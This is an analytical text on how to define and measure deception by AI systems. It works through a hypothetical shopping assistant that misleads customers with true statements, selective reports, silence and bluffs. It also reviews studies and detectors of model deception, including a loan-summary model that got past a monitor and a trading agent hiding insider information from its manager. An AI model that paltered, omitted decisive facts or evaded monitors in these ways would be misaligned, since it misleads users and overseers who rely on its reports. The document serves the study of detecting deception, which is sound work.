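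None of these changes can distinguish an honest mistake from a convenient belief, because in both cases the assistant has the same credence, sends the same message and leaves the customer with the same belief. The cases differ in how the assistant formed its credence. To find that out, the shop would have to check whether the credence changes with the test results or with the reward.

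## True statements, half-truths and silence

The shopping assistant has mostly misled customers by telling them things it did not believe. It could also sell the same phone by misleading them with true statements or silence. These cases are difficult for any definition that relies on false statements, because they contain none.

### Selling the phone without a false statement

In each of the next four cases, the phone's battery will fail. The customer's credence that it will last rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the customer buys the phone.

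| Case | What the assistant does | Its own credence |
|---|---|---|
| Implied falsehood | Says that a laboratory passed this model's battery last year | 0.1 |
| Selective report | Reports two tests that the battery passed and omits three that it failed | 0.13 |
| Silence | Gives no warning, although it usually warns customers about bad batteries | 0.1 |
| Double bluff | Says that the battery will probably fail, to a customer who distrusts it | 0.1 |

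All three conditions of the 2025 definition hold in every case. The purchase earns the assistant 10, buying is rational at a credence of 0.8, and the customer's credence differs from the assistant's by about 0.7. The words are true, but this makes no difference because none of the conditions refers to the truth of the signal.

In the first case, the battery did pass the laboratory's test, but the manufacturer has since switched to a cheaper one. The customer asked whether the phone in front of her would last, so she assumes that the answer is about the battery inside it. Philosophers of language call such an implied claim an implicature. A speaker can convey it without stating it because listeners assume that speakers are trying to be relevant and informative. The assistant could have added "but the manufacturer has changed the battery since then" without contradicting itself, so it implied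 the falsehood without stating it. Using true statements strategically to create a false impression is called paltering.

The selective report can mislead the customer without implying any particular falsehood. Suppose a good battery passes each test with a probability of 0.8 and a bad one with a probability of 0.4. Each pass then doubles the odds that the battery is good, and each failure divides them by three. The customer starts at even odds and learns of two passes, which makes the odds 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8. The assistant also knows about the three failures, so its odds are 4 to 27, or a credence of about 0.13. This half-truth works only because the customer doesn't know what the assistant could have told her. If she knew that there had been five tests and that the assistant always mentions a pass, she could work out that the battery had failed the other three.

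Silence can work in a similar way. Suppose half of the phones have bad batteries and the assistant warns customers about three quarters of those. It says nothing about the good phones or the remaining quarter of the bad ones, so a customer who hears no warning should have a credence of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8 that her phone's battery is good. If the assistant never commented on batteries, its silence would leave her at 0.5 and she wouldn't buy. The formal definition describes a signaler that "emits" a signal, which fits silence awkwardly, but *AI Deception* lists strategic omission among the forms of deception that researchers have observed.

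In the double bluff, the customer wrongly thinks that the assistant earns a commission on a rival phone. When it tells her that this phone's battery will probably fail, she suspects it of criticizing a good phone to sell her the other one. Artiga and Paternotte give a similar example, in which someone truthfully tells a distrustful listener that a road is very dangerous so that the listener will believe it is safe. They use it to show that a deceptive signal can be true. The example also refutes the idea that a signal misleads by making its own false content seem more probable, since this signal's content is true and the listener believes the opposite.

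The double bluff exposes a weakness in the three conditions. An honest assistant could give the same customer the same warning to steer her to another phone. She distrusts it and buys this one anyway, and the assistant earns its 10. All three conditions hold, so the honest warning counts as deceptive. Requiring the signal to move her belief away from the assistant's doesn't help, because the honest warning did that too. The shop could tell the two assistants apart by comparing which customers they warn. An honest assistant would warn everyone about a bad battery, while one that had learned to double-bluff would warn mainly the customers who distrust it.

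### When hiding the truth becomes deceiving

No message can include everything. A shelf label might have room for only "large battery", which leaves a customer unsure how large it is. Birch argues that useful but ambiguous information should not count as deceptive, because a signaler with too few signals may be doing its best to help. A definition therefore has to distinguish leaving something out from deceiving.

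Artiga and Paternotte hold that a deceiver must cause the receiver to acquire or keep a false representation. They classify merely preventing the receiver from acquiring a true one as hiding the truth, not deception. They had mentioned this as a possible form of deception in their earlier functional definition but left it out of the later version. They argue that if hiding the truth were enough, probably all mimicry would be deceptive.

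That would include the monarch and viceroy butterflies, although a bird that avoids both is not making a mistake, since both taste unpleasant. A bird that avoids a harmless dronefly because it has stripes like a honeybee's is mistaking it for an insect that stings.

Camouflage can mislead an animal or just leave it uninformed. If a bird looks at a moth on a tree trunk and registers that there is no prey there, the camouflage has maintained a false representation. If the bird registers nothing about prey, it has only failed to learn something. Artiga and Paternotte think the difference matters little.

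How a definition treats silence matters more when the signaler is an AI system that is supposed to help people. Suppose one customer is 80% confident that the phone's battery is good because a friend recommended the phone, and another buys the phone for its camera without thinking about the battery. The assistant knows that the battery is bad and tells neither of them. On Artiga and Paternotte's view, the assistant could have deceived the first customer, if its silence has the function of maintaining her false belief, but not the second. Kenton and colleagues could count both as deceived, because they want AI systems to cooperate with people and so accept that withholding a signal can deceive.

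The two views may differ less than they seem to. People who buy a phone usually assume that nothing is seriously wrong with it, even if they never think about the battery. If that assumption counts as a belief, the assistant's silence maintains a false belief in both customers.

Kenton and colleagues' definition has a different problem, which comes from Searcy and Nowicki's. It requires the receiver's response to be appropriate "if Y means X". Birch points out that fleeing from an alarm call would also be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming. Taken literally, the definition would make an alarm call deceptive whenever the caller benefits and there are no poachers. The solution is to require that the signal mean X to the receiver, in the sense that signalers usually produce it when X is true.

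This matters even more for silence, because people can read almost anything into it. Suppose the assistant doesn't tell a customer that another shop sells the phone for less. Her decision to buy it here would be appropriate if the silence meant "this is the lowest price anywhere", which is false. But a shop's assistant doesn't usually tell customers about rivals' prices, so its silence doesn't mean that. If she had instead hired an assistant to find her the best price, she could reasonably take its silence to mean there was no better offer.

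Withholding the truth is therefore deceptive when the receiver has good reason to expect the signaler to disclose it and draws a false conclusion from its silence. The expectation may come from the signaler's role or from its past behaviour, as with the assistant that usually warns customers. Kenton and colleagues' appeal to cooperation is best understood as a claim about what people are entitled to expect from AI systems. It doesn't imply that an assistant deceives people whenever it leaves out something useful.

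Expectations also affect how to repair the misalignment condition. When the assistant sends a message, we can compare what the customer believes with what she would have believed if it had sent nothing. That comparison is useless for silence, because it compares silence with itself. It is better to compare her beliefs with what she would have believed if the assistant had followed the practice she was relying on.

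### The prosecutor and the judge

A signaler can also influence people by choosing what evidence to collect, even if it discloses everything it finds. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how strong this influence can be with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible.

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers.) The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

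If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent. His best option is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After a "guilty" result, the judge's credence in guilt is 30/60, or 0.5, so she convicts.

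| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty, and she makes no error of reasoning. The prosecutor can't get a higher conviction rate. Averaged over all defendants, a rational judge's credence in guilt after the investigation must equal the 0.3 she started with. She convicts only when her credence is at least 0.5, so she can convict at most 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of defendants. She judges 70 of every 100 defendants correctly, the same number as with no investigation, and the 30 she misjudges are innocent people she convicts.

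*AI Deception* cites Bayesian persuasion as an example of how deception can bring a strategic advantage, and describes it as selectively disclosing information to manipulate an opponent's beliefs. But the prosecutor example doesn't meet the survey's own definition of deception. It meets the gain condition, since the prosecutor wants convictions, and it meets the rationality condition. It fails the misalignment condition because the prosecutor starts with the same credence as the judge, sees the same result and has no other information, so after a "guilty" result they both have a credence of 0.5. The survey's description doesn't fit the model well either, because the prosecutor chooses what to find out and then discloses all of it.

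The definition classifies the case differently if the prosecutor already knows the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow say their model also covers signalers who can't avoid learning everything but can commit to a rule for what they reveal, such as a school that gives its students only broad grades. Suppose the prosecutor knows that a defendant is innocent, and the agreed procedure produces a "guilty" result. The judge's credence in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 while the prosecutor's stays at 0, so the misalignment condition holds. The judge still has the same evidence, forms the same belief and gives the same verdict as before.

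The shop could exploit this. Suppose half of its phones have good batteries, and it orders a test that all the good batteries and two thirds of the bad ones pass. After a pass, a customer who knows this has a credence of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6 that the battery is good, which makes her indifferent between buying and not buying. If she buys when indifferent, the shop sells 83 per cent of its phones. It would sell the same number if every assistant knew which batteries were good and two thirds of them lied about the bad ones. But if the shop uses the weak test and tells the assistant nothing about a phone's battery except the result, the assistant has the same credence as the customer, and the misalignment condition fails. As with convenient beliefs, a company can keep its system from meeting the definition by controlling what the system knows.

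This loophole is narrow, because it works only if customers know how weak the test is. A customer who thinks no bad battery could pass would have a credence of 1 after a pass. If the assistant knows how the test works, its own credence is 0.6, so the misalignment condition holds again. The same applies to a coding agent that chooses which tests to run on its own code. If it tells a programmer exactly what the tests cover and has no other reason to doubt the code, she can judge the result as well as it can. If it reports only that "all tests pass", it may leave her far more confident than it is.

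Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that letting the prosecutor withhold results would not change which outcomes are possible, provided the judge can verify whatever he reports and knows which investigation he ran. The selective report fails for the same reason on a customer who knows how many tests there were. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, doubt that there is always a clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as an example. Asking whether the receiver knows how the speaker selected the facts seems a good way to look for such a line.

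### Measuring deception by the listener's regret

Another approach judges a message by its effect on the listener, whether or not the words are true. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for not judging statements one at a time. Speakers often can't tell the whole truth, and true statements can mislead. A false statement may bring a listener with mistaken beliefs closer to the truth, and one that makes her beliefs less accurate may still lead her to act more in line with her own goals.

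They measure deception by the listener's regret. This is the reward she would have got by acting on her initial beliefs minus the reward she gets by acting on her beliefs after hearing from the speaker, added up over the conversation. If regret is positive, she would have been better off without the conversation, and they call the speaker deceptive. If it is negative they call the speaker altruistic, and if it is zero, neutral. (The equation as printed subtracts the other way round, but their explanation makes the intended meaning clear.)

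"Reward" can mean how well things turn out for the listener, which gives task regret, or how accurate her beliefs are, which gives belief regret. To see which measure matches ordinary judgments, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate the deceptiveness of short interactions on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw ten interactions from each of three settings: a house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist and small talk between colleagues. The table gives the correlation between the human ratings and each measure, including ratings by GPT-4.

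| Setting | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

In all three settings, people's ratings followed the effect on the listener's beliefs more closely than the effect on her outcomes. A measure combining both effects did best, but some of its advantage may come from the researchers' use of regression to learn how to combine them. Even this measure was only weakly related to the ratings in the nutrition setting.

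Regret handles the implied falsehood well because we can calculate it without deciding what the words implied or what the assistant believed. The customer wouldn't have bought the phone at a credence of 0.5. After the message she buys it and loses 60, so her task regret is 60, even though every word was true.

Half-truths are harder to classify because they can improve some beliefs while making others worse. Suppose the phone has a good camera, a fast processor and a bad battery, and the customer has a credence of 0.5 that each part is good. The assistant truthfully convinces her of the first two and doesn't mention the battery. She assumes the rest of the phone is well made too, so her credence that the battery is good rises to 0.7 and she buys the phone. The total distance between her credences and the facts, calculated as in the belief-misalignment score, falls from 1.5 to 0.7. Belief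 regret is therefore negative and the assistant counts as altruistic, but her task regret is 60. Abdulhai and colleagues leave open a similar question, whether a speaker is deceptive if the listener's beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate on the points that affect her reward.

Regret also misses some kinds of silence. If a customer already has a credence of 0.8 because of a friend's recommendation, and the assistant keeps quiet about the fault, she does what she would have done without the assistant, so her regret is zero. One could instead compare her result with what she would have got if the assistant had told her everything. But then any incomplete message that leaves her worse off would count as deceptive, including a label that had no room for more.

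Regret also doesn't separate deception from honest mistakes. If the assistant sincerely believes that the battery will last and it fails, the customer's regret is 60. If the assistant lies and the battery happens to last, her regret is −40, so the liar counts as altruistic. The prosecutor counts as neutral on average, because the judge gives 70 correct verdicts with or without his investigation. Regret is therefore a better guide than fact-checking to the damage a half-truth does, but it doesn't show whether the speaker deceived anyone.

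### Language models that mislead with true statements

An experiment on people suggests that language models can palter effectively. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories. Even when they restricted it to true claims, it largely succeeded in misleading people without saying anything explicitly false. The researchers had told the model to mislead, so the result doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted. Across the study as a whole, they found substantial effects on belief but not on sharing. That matters for the 2025 definition, which requires the receiver to act as well as believe something.

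Training may encourage paltering even if nobody asks for it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide a model's training, is associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering. This may be because raters penalise false statements they notice but reward answers that leave a good impression, so a paltering answer can avoid the penalty and still earn the reward. The paper also reports that prompting models to reason step by step increased paltering.

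*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) studies how models present facts when they are given a goal to promote. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and education. Each describes someone considering an option and gives six facts that are true in the scenario, three for the option and three against. A model summarises the facts twice, once neutrally to support the person's decision and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wants to increase enrolment. The prompt doesn't tell the model to mislead anyone, and the model could pursue the goal by openly recommending the option. The researchers compared the two summaries on five measures for 12 model configurations.

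| Measure | What a positive score means | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The summary covers favourable facts more fully than adverse ones, compared with the neutral version | −0.004 to 0.031 |
| Emphasis | A larger share of the words is about favourable facts | −0.028 to 0.146 |
| Ordering | Favourable facts come earlier | 0.035 to 0.171 |
| Specificity | The summary leaves out more of the numbers | −0.005 to 0.039 |
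| Framing | The wording favours the institution's goal more | 0.146 to 0.305 |

The models hardly ever dropped inconvenient facts. Even the highest selection score, from Llama 3.1 8B, amounts to a net shift of about 15 facts across all 160 scenarios. But every model put favourable facts earlier and chose more flattering wording, such as calling a maximum cost "just $8,900". A test for only false or missing facts would have found little wrong with most of these summaries.

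It is less clear whether the summaries were deceptive. Giannouris and colleagues measured changes in the text, not in what readers believed or did. If a reader sees all six facts and weighs them correctly, putting the good news first may not mislead her. The gain is also defined only by the goal in the prompt. To apply the three conditions, researchers would have to show both summaries to people and compare their credences and decisions.

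Few tests cover this kind of behaviour. The April 2026 survey *From Hallucination to Scheming* divides deceptive outputs by mechanism into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion. Pragmatic distortion covers technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature, such as a real citation used out of context. The survey examined 50 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. All 50 test for fabrication, but only nine for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none focuses mainly on it. *JANUS*, published two months later, begins to fill that gap.

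The survey attributes the gap to the difficulty of testing these behaviours. Researchers testing for omission have to specify what the model should have said, and those testing for pragmatic distortion have to judge what a reader would infer. The survey suggests that developers of existing factual tests add versions that check whether a model reports all the relevant facts and whether its framing could mislead. It also warns that a strategically deceptive system might use pragmatic distortion rather than other kinds of deception because it is the hardest to detect and penalise.

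In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such behaviour automatically. Their method uses information manipulation theory, which Steven McCornack proposed in 1992 to explain how people deceive one another by tampering with otherwise truthful information. McCornack identified four ways to do this: leaving out or burying information (quantity), distorting or inventing it (quality), changing the subject (relation) and being vague or obscure (manner).

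In DECOR, one language model splits the information given to the tested model into single facts and weights each from 1 (background) to 3 (could decide the matter). A second language model compares each fact with the tested model's response and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of the four dimensions. DECOR averages the four scores for each fact, then takes the weighted average over all the facts.

Suppose the shopping assistant knows that a battery passed two tests (weight 3), that it failed three (weight 3) and that the phone comes in blue (weight 1). It omits the failures and reports the other two facts accurately. If the failures score 1 for quantity and 0 on the other three dimensions, their average is 0.25, and the overall score is 3 × 0.25 / 7, or about 0.11. A response that mentioned all three facts but was moderately vague about each, scoring 0.66 for manner, would get about 0.17. A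 customer would usually be better off with the vague response, because it mentions the failures. Averaging seems to understate a single decisive omission. But when Cai and colleagues used the highest of the four scores for each fact instead, DECOR did worse with every model they tried. They suggest that models tend to spread manipulation over several dimensions.

The test of DECOR used 600 responses from the model DeepSeek-R1 to prompts designed to tempt or pressure it into deceiving, such as one about a financial adviser under pressure to misrepresent risk. Two experts labelled each response as deceptive or honest and agreed closely. With GPT-4o doing the analysis, DECOR had a 0.935 probability of scoring a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. Asking GPT-4o directly whether a response was deceptive reached 0.899, and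 the best rival method reached 0.931. DECOR's best result was 0.974, with Claude Opus 4.6.

It did much worse on longer interactions. The figure was 0.654 on 47 conversations of up to ten rounds, although simply asking GPT-4o did worse than guessing, at 0.399. The labels for these conversations also differ from the functional definition, because they count failed attempts to cheat someone as deceptive.

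The results also do not show how well DECOR detects deception that uses only true statements. When Cai and colleagues removed one dimension at a time, removing quality, which covers false and distorted facts, reduced accuracy the most. Many of the deceptive responses therefore probably contained falsehoods that a fact-checker could also have found. A better test would use only responses in which every statement is true. DECOR also needs the information the model had. A shop could supply the results of all five battery tests, but a customer would have only the two passes.

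## Whether the definition can do without intention

A customer told about the two tests a battery passed, but not the three it failed, may want to know whether the shopping assistant meant to mislead her. The 2025 definition lets researchers classify the assistant's message without answering that question. This is convenient because effects are easier to observe than intentions. The shop can find out what customers believe and buy with and without the message, but it has no comparable way to find out what the assistant was trying to do. The customer also loses the same 60 whether or not the assistant meant to mislead her.

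### How belief comes back in

The main objection is that the definition leaves out one mental state and keeps another:

1. Researchers leave intention out because they cannot reliably tell which mental states a language model has, if any.
2. The misalignment condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's, so nobody can apply it without deciding what the signaler believes.
3. Establishing what a language model believes is about as hard as establishing what it intends.
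4. The definition therefore depends on the kind of judgment it was meant to avoid.

Premise 1 is close to the reason *AI Deception* gives for a functional definition. Premise 2 follows from the wording of the misalignment condition, though that wording could change. If the condition referred to the facts instead, it would exclude lies that happen to be true. If it referred to the documents the system had access to, researchers would have to assume the system had understood them.

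Premise 3 is easier to resist, because researchers can define belief by behaviour. Suppose the shopping assistant also manages the shop's stock. It tells customers that a phone's battery will last, but it orders far more replacement batteries for that phone than for any other. Those orders are good evidence that the assistant believes, in the behavioural sense, that the battery is bad, whatever goes on inside it.

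This reply preserves the misalignment condition but weakens the case for leaving intention out. If researchers can infer a belief from the assistant's orders, they can look for an intention in the same way, by checking whether the assistant would still praise the battery if praise didn't affect sales.

### Belief and intention defined by choices

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, define both states by behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game in which arrows show what affects what and what each player can observe. Researchers can change one part of it, such as what a player observes, and work out how the players' choices would change. The definitions rely on such changes:

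- **Belief:** an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.
- **Intention:** an agent intends an outcome if that outcome was its reason for choosing one policy over another.
- **Deception:** a signaler deceives a target if it intends to bring about the target's decision and the target has a false belief that the signaler does not share.

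The second half of the definition of belief excludes claims that don't affect what the agent does. A customer who would buy a phone for its camera, no matter what she learned about the battery, has no belief about the battery under this definition.

Under the test in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made an alternative policy equally attractive. Suppose the shopping assistant earns 10 per sale and nothing else. If the sale were certain, an honest answer would earn as much as a false one, so the assistant praised the battery in order to cause the sale. The test also excludes the slip about the museum's closing time, which the gain condition has trouble excluding. The visitor would have given the same thanks for the right time, so the thanks were no reason to write the wrong one.

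Ward and colleagues also check their definition on two kinds of accident. In one case, a submarine tells another where a minefield is, but noise garbles the message and the second submarine ends up with a false belief. This is not deception, because the sender did not intend it. In the other case, a tennis umpire calls a ball in when it was out. This is not deception either, because the umpire believes the call. Neither case is deception under the 2025 definition, as long as the sender gains nothing from the other submarine's mistake.

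### A bluff that leaves the target's credence unchanged

The definitions disagree more in Ward and colleagues' main example, a game between a signaler and a target who may attack it. The signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice but not the signaler's strength. The signaler gets 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

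| Signaler's strength and choice | Payoff if the target attacks | Payoff if the target does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |

The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaler or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the signaler always defends and the target attacks only if the signaler retreats. A weak signaler gets 2 by defending. It would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack. When the signaler defends, the target expects 0.9 from leaving it alone and 0.1 from attacking.

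Suppose the signaler is weak. To find out what it intends, we compare its policy of always defending with an honest policy, under which strong signalers defend and weak ones retreat. Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, and the honest policy is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were never going to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3 and always defending would still be worth 2.9. The signaler would then choose the honest policy, so its reason for always defending is to prevent an attack.

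The target acts as it would if it had observed that the signaler was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaler was weak. It therefore believes, falsely, that the signaler is strong. The signaler does not believe this, because it would defend either way. So the weak signaler has deceived the target.

But because both types defend, the signal leaves the target's credence that the signaler is strong at 0.9. Fallis and Lewis would say that the signal does not mislead, because it makes the target's credences no less accurate. Whether it is deceptive under the 2025 definition depends on whether we repair the misalignment condition to require that the signal move the receiver's belief away from the signaler's.

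| Definition | Weak signaler defends | Strong signaler defends |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| 2025 definition, read literally | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| 2025 definition, repaired | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

Read literally, the 2025 definition counts the weak signaler as deceptive because it avoids an attack, the target responds rationally, and their credences differ by 0.9. It also counts the strong signaler as deceptive, even though it acts honestly, because its credence still differs from the target's by 0.1.

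Whether the weak signaler's bluff seems deceptive depends on what we compare it with. Under the honest policy, the signaler would have retreated and the target would have known it was weak. But if the target had seen nothing, its credence would still have been 0.9. The target has also allowed for the bluff, like the wary customer who knows that some assistants are dishonest.

Ward and colleagues can say that the target has a false belief only because they treat acting on a claim as believing it. The target would leave a defending signaler alone if its credence that the signaler was strong were anything above 0.5, so even at 0.51 it would count as believing this. They acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale.

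Using Ward and colleagues' definition of belief to support the misalignment condition creates another problem. The signaler has seen that it is weak, but it would also have defended if it were strong, so it does not count as believing that it is weak. The 2025 definition then has no signaler belief to compare with the target's. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem because they require only that the signaler not believe the false claim.

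Since the definition refers only to choices, a program can apply it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that checks every possible situation in a game for deception. They used it as a shield during training, so the signaler could adopt a better policy only if the program found no deception in it. In the war game, the signaler learned to bluff without the shield but learned the best honest policy with it.

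An older method, which trains the signaler as if it could not influence the target, worked equally well in this game. In another game, where the signaler could earn something only by influencing the target, the older method failed but the shield still produced honest reports. Both games have only a few possible situations and known payoffs, so the results do not show that anyone could run the same check on a language model.

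### Why a language model's beliefs are hard to establish

We usually work out what someone believes from what they do and what they want. A hungry dog that walks past an unattended plate of food probably hasn't noticed it. Smith and colleagues point out that this inference works for animals because we can guess that they want food, safety and mates. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two would explain the same output.

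Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps us predict the system's behaviour. Programmers ascribe beliefs in this way when they say that a model "thinks" they are using different software and correct the prompt. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* distinguishes describing a model's beliefs from describing the algorithm it runs. A belief may predict a model's answers well even if researchers cannot find any single part of the network that corresponds to it.

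One difficulty is telling strategic deception from a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators just by looking like a stick. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for cases like the poker player's bluff. They suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the opossum.

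Most cases are less clear. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but say only further investigation could settle the question. Someone who only wants to stop unfair loan decisions does not need to know which explanation is right.

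Role-play causes a different problem. The MASK benchmark, which Ren and colleagues built to test whether models lie, has a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel.

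Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether prompts like this one were likely to come up in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model is writing fiction, the President is only a character, and the real user knows that there are no documents. The user's belief then matches the model's, so the reply would not be deception under the 2025 definition. But applying the definition this way still requires knowing how the model interprets the prompt.

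A prompt can also change what a model believes, as seems to have happened when Gemini believed it was Qwen. The prompt "pretend you are Qwen" had a different effect, which suggests that Gemini was not simply following an instruction to stay in character in the first case. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model still holds a belief it expressed in an earlier conversation.

Finally, a model that only chats can only make statements, so if it contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement reflects its belief. The orders for replacement batteries are better evidence because they are actions that conflict with what the assistant tells customers. For this reason, Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as agents, although such behaviour can also have several explanations.

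Even a perfect record of a model's answers may not show whether it reports its own beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable. In their example, engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct. If the engineers make no mistakes during training, a model that reports its own best guess and a model that predicts what the engineers would say can earn the same reward. The two differ only later, on code with faults the engineers would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that training that rewards only behaviour, and does not otherwise favour one capable system over another, cannot guarantee an honest one. This does not refute behavioural definitions of belief, because the two models would behave differently in some situations, but in those situations people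 cannot tell which answer is right.

### Beliefs and desires that a thermostat can have

Berger instead looks for states that function like beliefs and desires but may lack some of what people normally mean by those words. A generalised belief that p and a generalised desire for q are states that together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. They must also be separable, so that changing either one can change the behaviour.

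A thermostat barely qualifies. If it measures 17 degrees and its target is 20, it turns the heating on. It would turn the heating off if it measured 22, or if its target were 15. Its measurement works like a belief and its target like a desire, though only about temperature. A table does not qualify, even if its designer gave it four legs so that people could sit at it, because it cannot do anything else. An animal's alarm call may not qualify either, if the same sight always triggers the same call.

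"Function" here means the reason the state exists, as it does in function-based accounts of deception. This allows beliefs to be false. If developers train a model to please users, for instance, a belief that every user's idea is brilliant could be useful to it. Berger therefore expects these states to be less controversial than real beliefs. Some philosophers require the states that represent truth in a model to be accurate, consistent with one another, similar across subjects and used in producing its answers. A generalised belief has to meet only the last of these in full.

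Berger defines strategic deception as the result of a generalised desire for someone to be wrong, combined with a generalised belief about what will make them wrong. Berger argues that definitions without such states cannot reliably separate deception from error. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, when there isn't one. When a user asks, the model says the emoji exists and links to a forum post. The answer is deceptive under Tarsney's definition, because it moves the user away from what the evidence supports, but not under Berger's, because the model believes it. The 2025 definition also excludes this case, but only because it refers to the signaler's belief. That is awkward for a definition that is supposed to avoid mental states, but the definition would be worse without the reference to belief.

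There is some evidence that language models have suitable internal states. Berger cites an experiment in which researchers told models to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. The results suggest that one set of internal states represents whether a statement is true and another influences what the model answers. Other research suggests that models represent what others believe. Researchers still need to show that a model produces a misleading answer because it represents the answer's effect on the listener.

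### The coin-flip machine

Shkolnikov argues that no definition based only on behaviour can show that deception explains an output. The example is a machine that tosses one coin to determine whether it trades on insider information and another to determine whether it admits trading. With fair coins, it trades and then denies it a quarter of the time. If its designer weighted the second coin so that the machine denied trading nine times out of ten, that figure would rise to 45 per cent. Someone who saw only those cases might conclude that the machine was hiding its crimes, but the second toss doesn't depend on the first.

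The machine's report can still meet the 2025 conditions. Suppose a manager reads a false denial and lets the machine keep its profits. The machine gains, the manager acts reasonably, and the manager's belief differs from the machine's record of the trade. To exclude the machine, we need the markers of strategy that Chen and colleagues add to their definition. These must include a check that denial becomes more likely when it is more useful, because even a weighted coin produces denials that recur and affect the manager. The machine fails this check because it denies trading just as often when it has not traded.

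Shkolnikov accepts that a behavioural definition such as Park and colleagues' is useful for classifying risks, because a false report can do the same damage whatever caused it. To explain such a report, researchers must also establish that the model preferred the false answer, that it did so because the answer would mislead someone, and where the strategy came from.

A language model scores every possible next word, and the software around it often selects a word partly at random. Random selection can therefore produce a false answer even when the model scores the true one higher. In one test, Shkolnikov asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B questions about an equipment log. With the usual settings, the software could select the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. About a fifth of the answers sampled in those cases were false.

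To test whether the effect on the reader matters, Shkolnikov used a story about an automated trader, Alpha, that has received inside information and must report to its manager, Amy. In one version, Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot mislead her. In another, she knows only what Alpha reports. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

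This is much better evidence than a false report alone, because it shows that the models' preferences depended on whether Amy could be misled. But the effect was much smaller when the question was worded negatively rather than positively, dropping from 59 points to 8 for Gemma and from 25 to 1 for Qwen.

The origin of the strategy was harder to establish. Shkolnikov gave the models a goal that concealment would serve, and in another condition also told them how to conceal the tip. Adding these instructions raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even a model that conceals the tip without such instructions may be repeating a strategy from its training data. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading a misleading script that someone else wrote.

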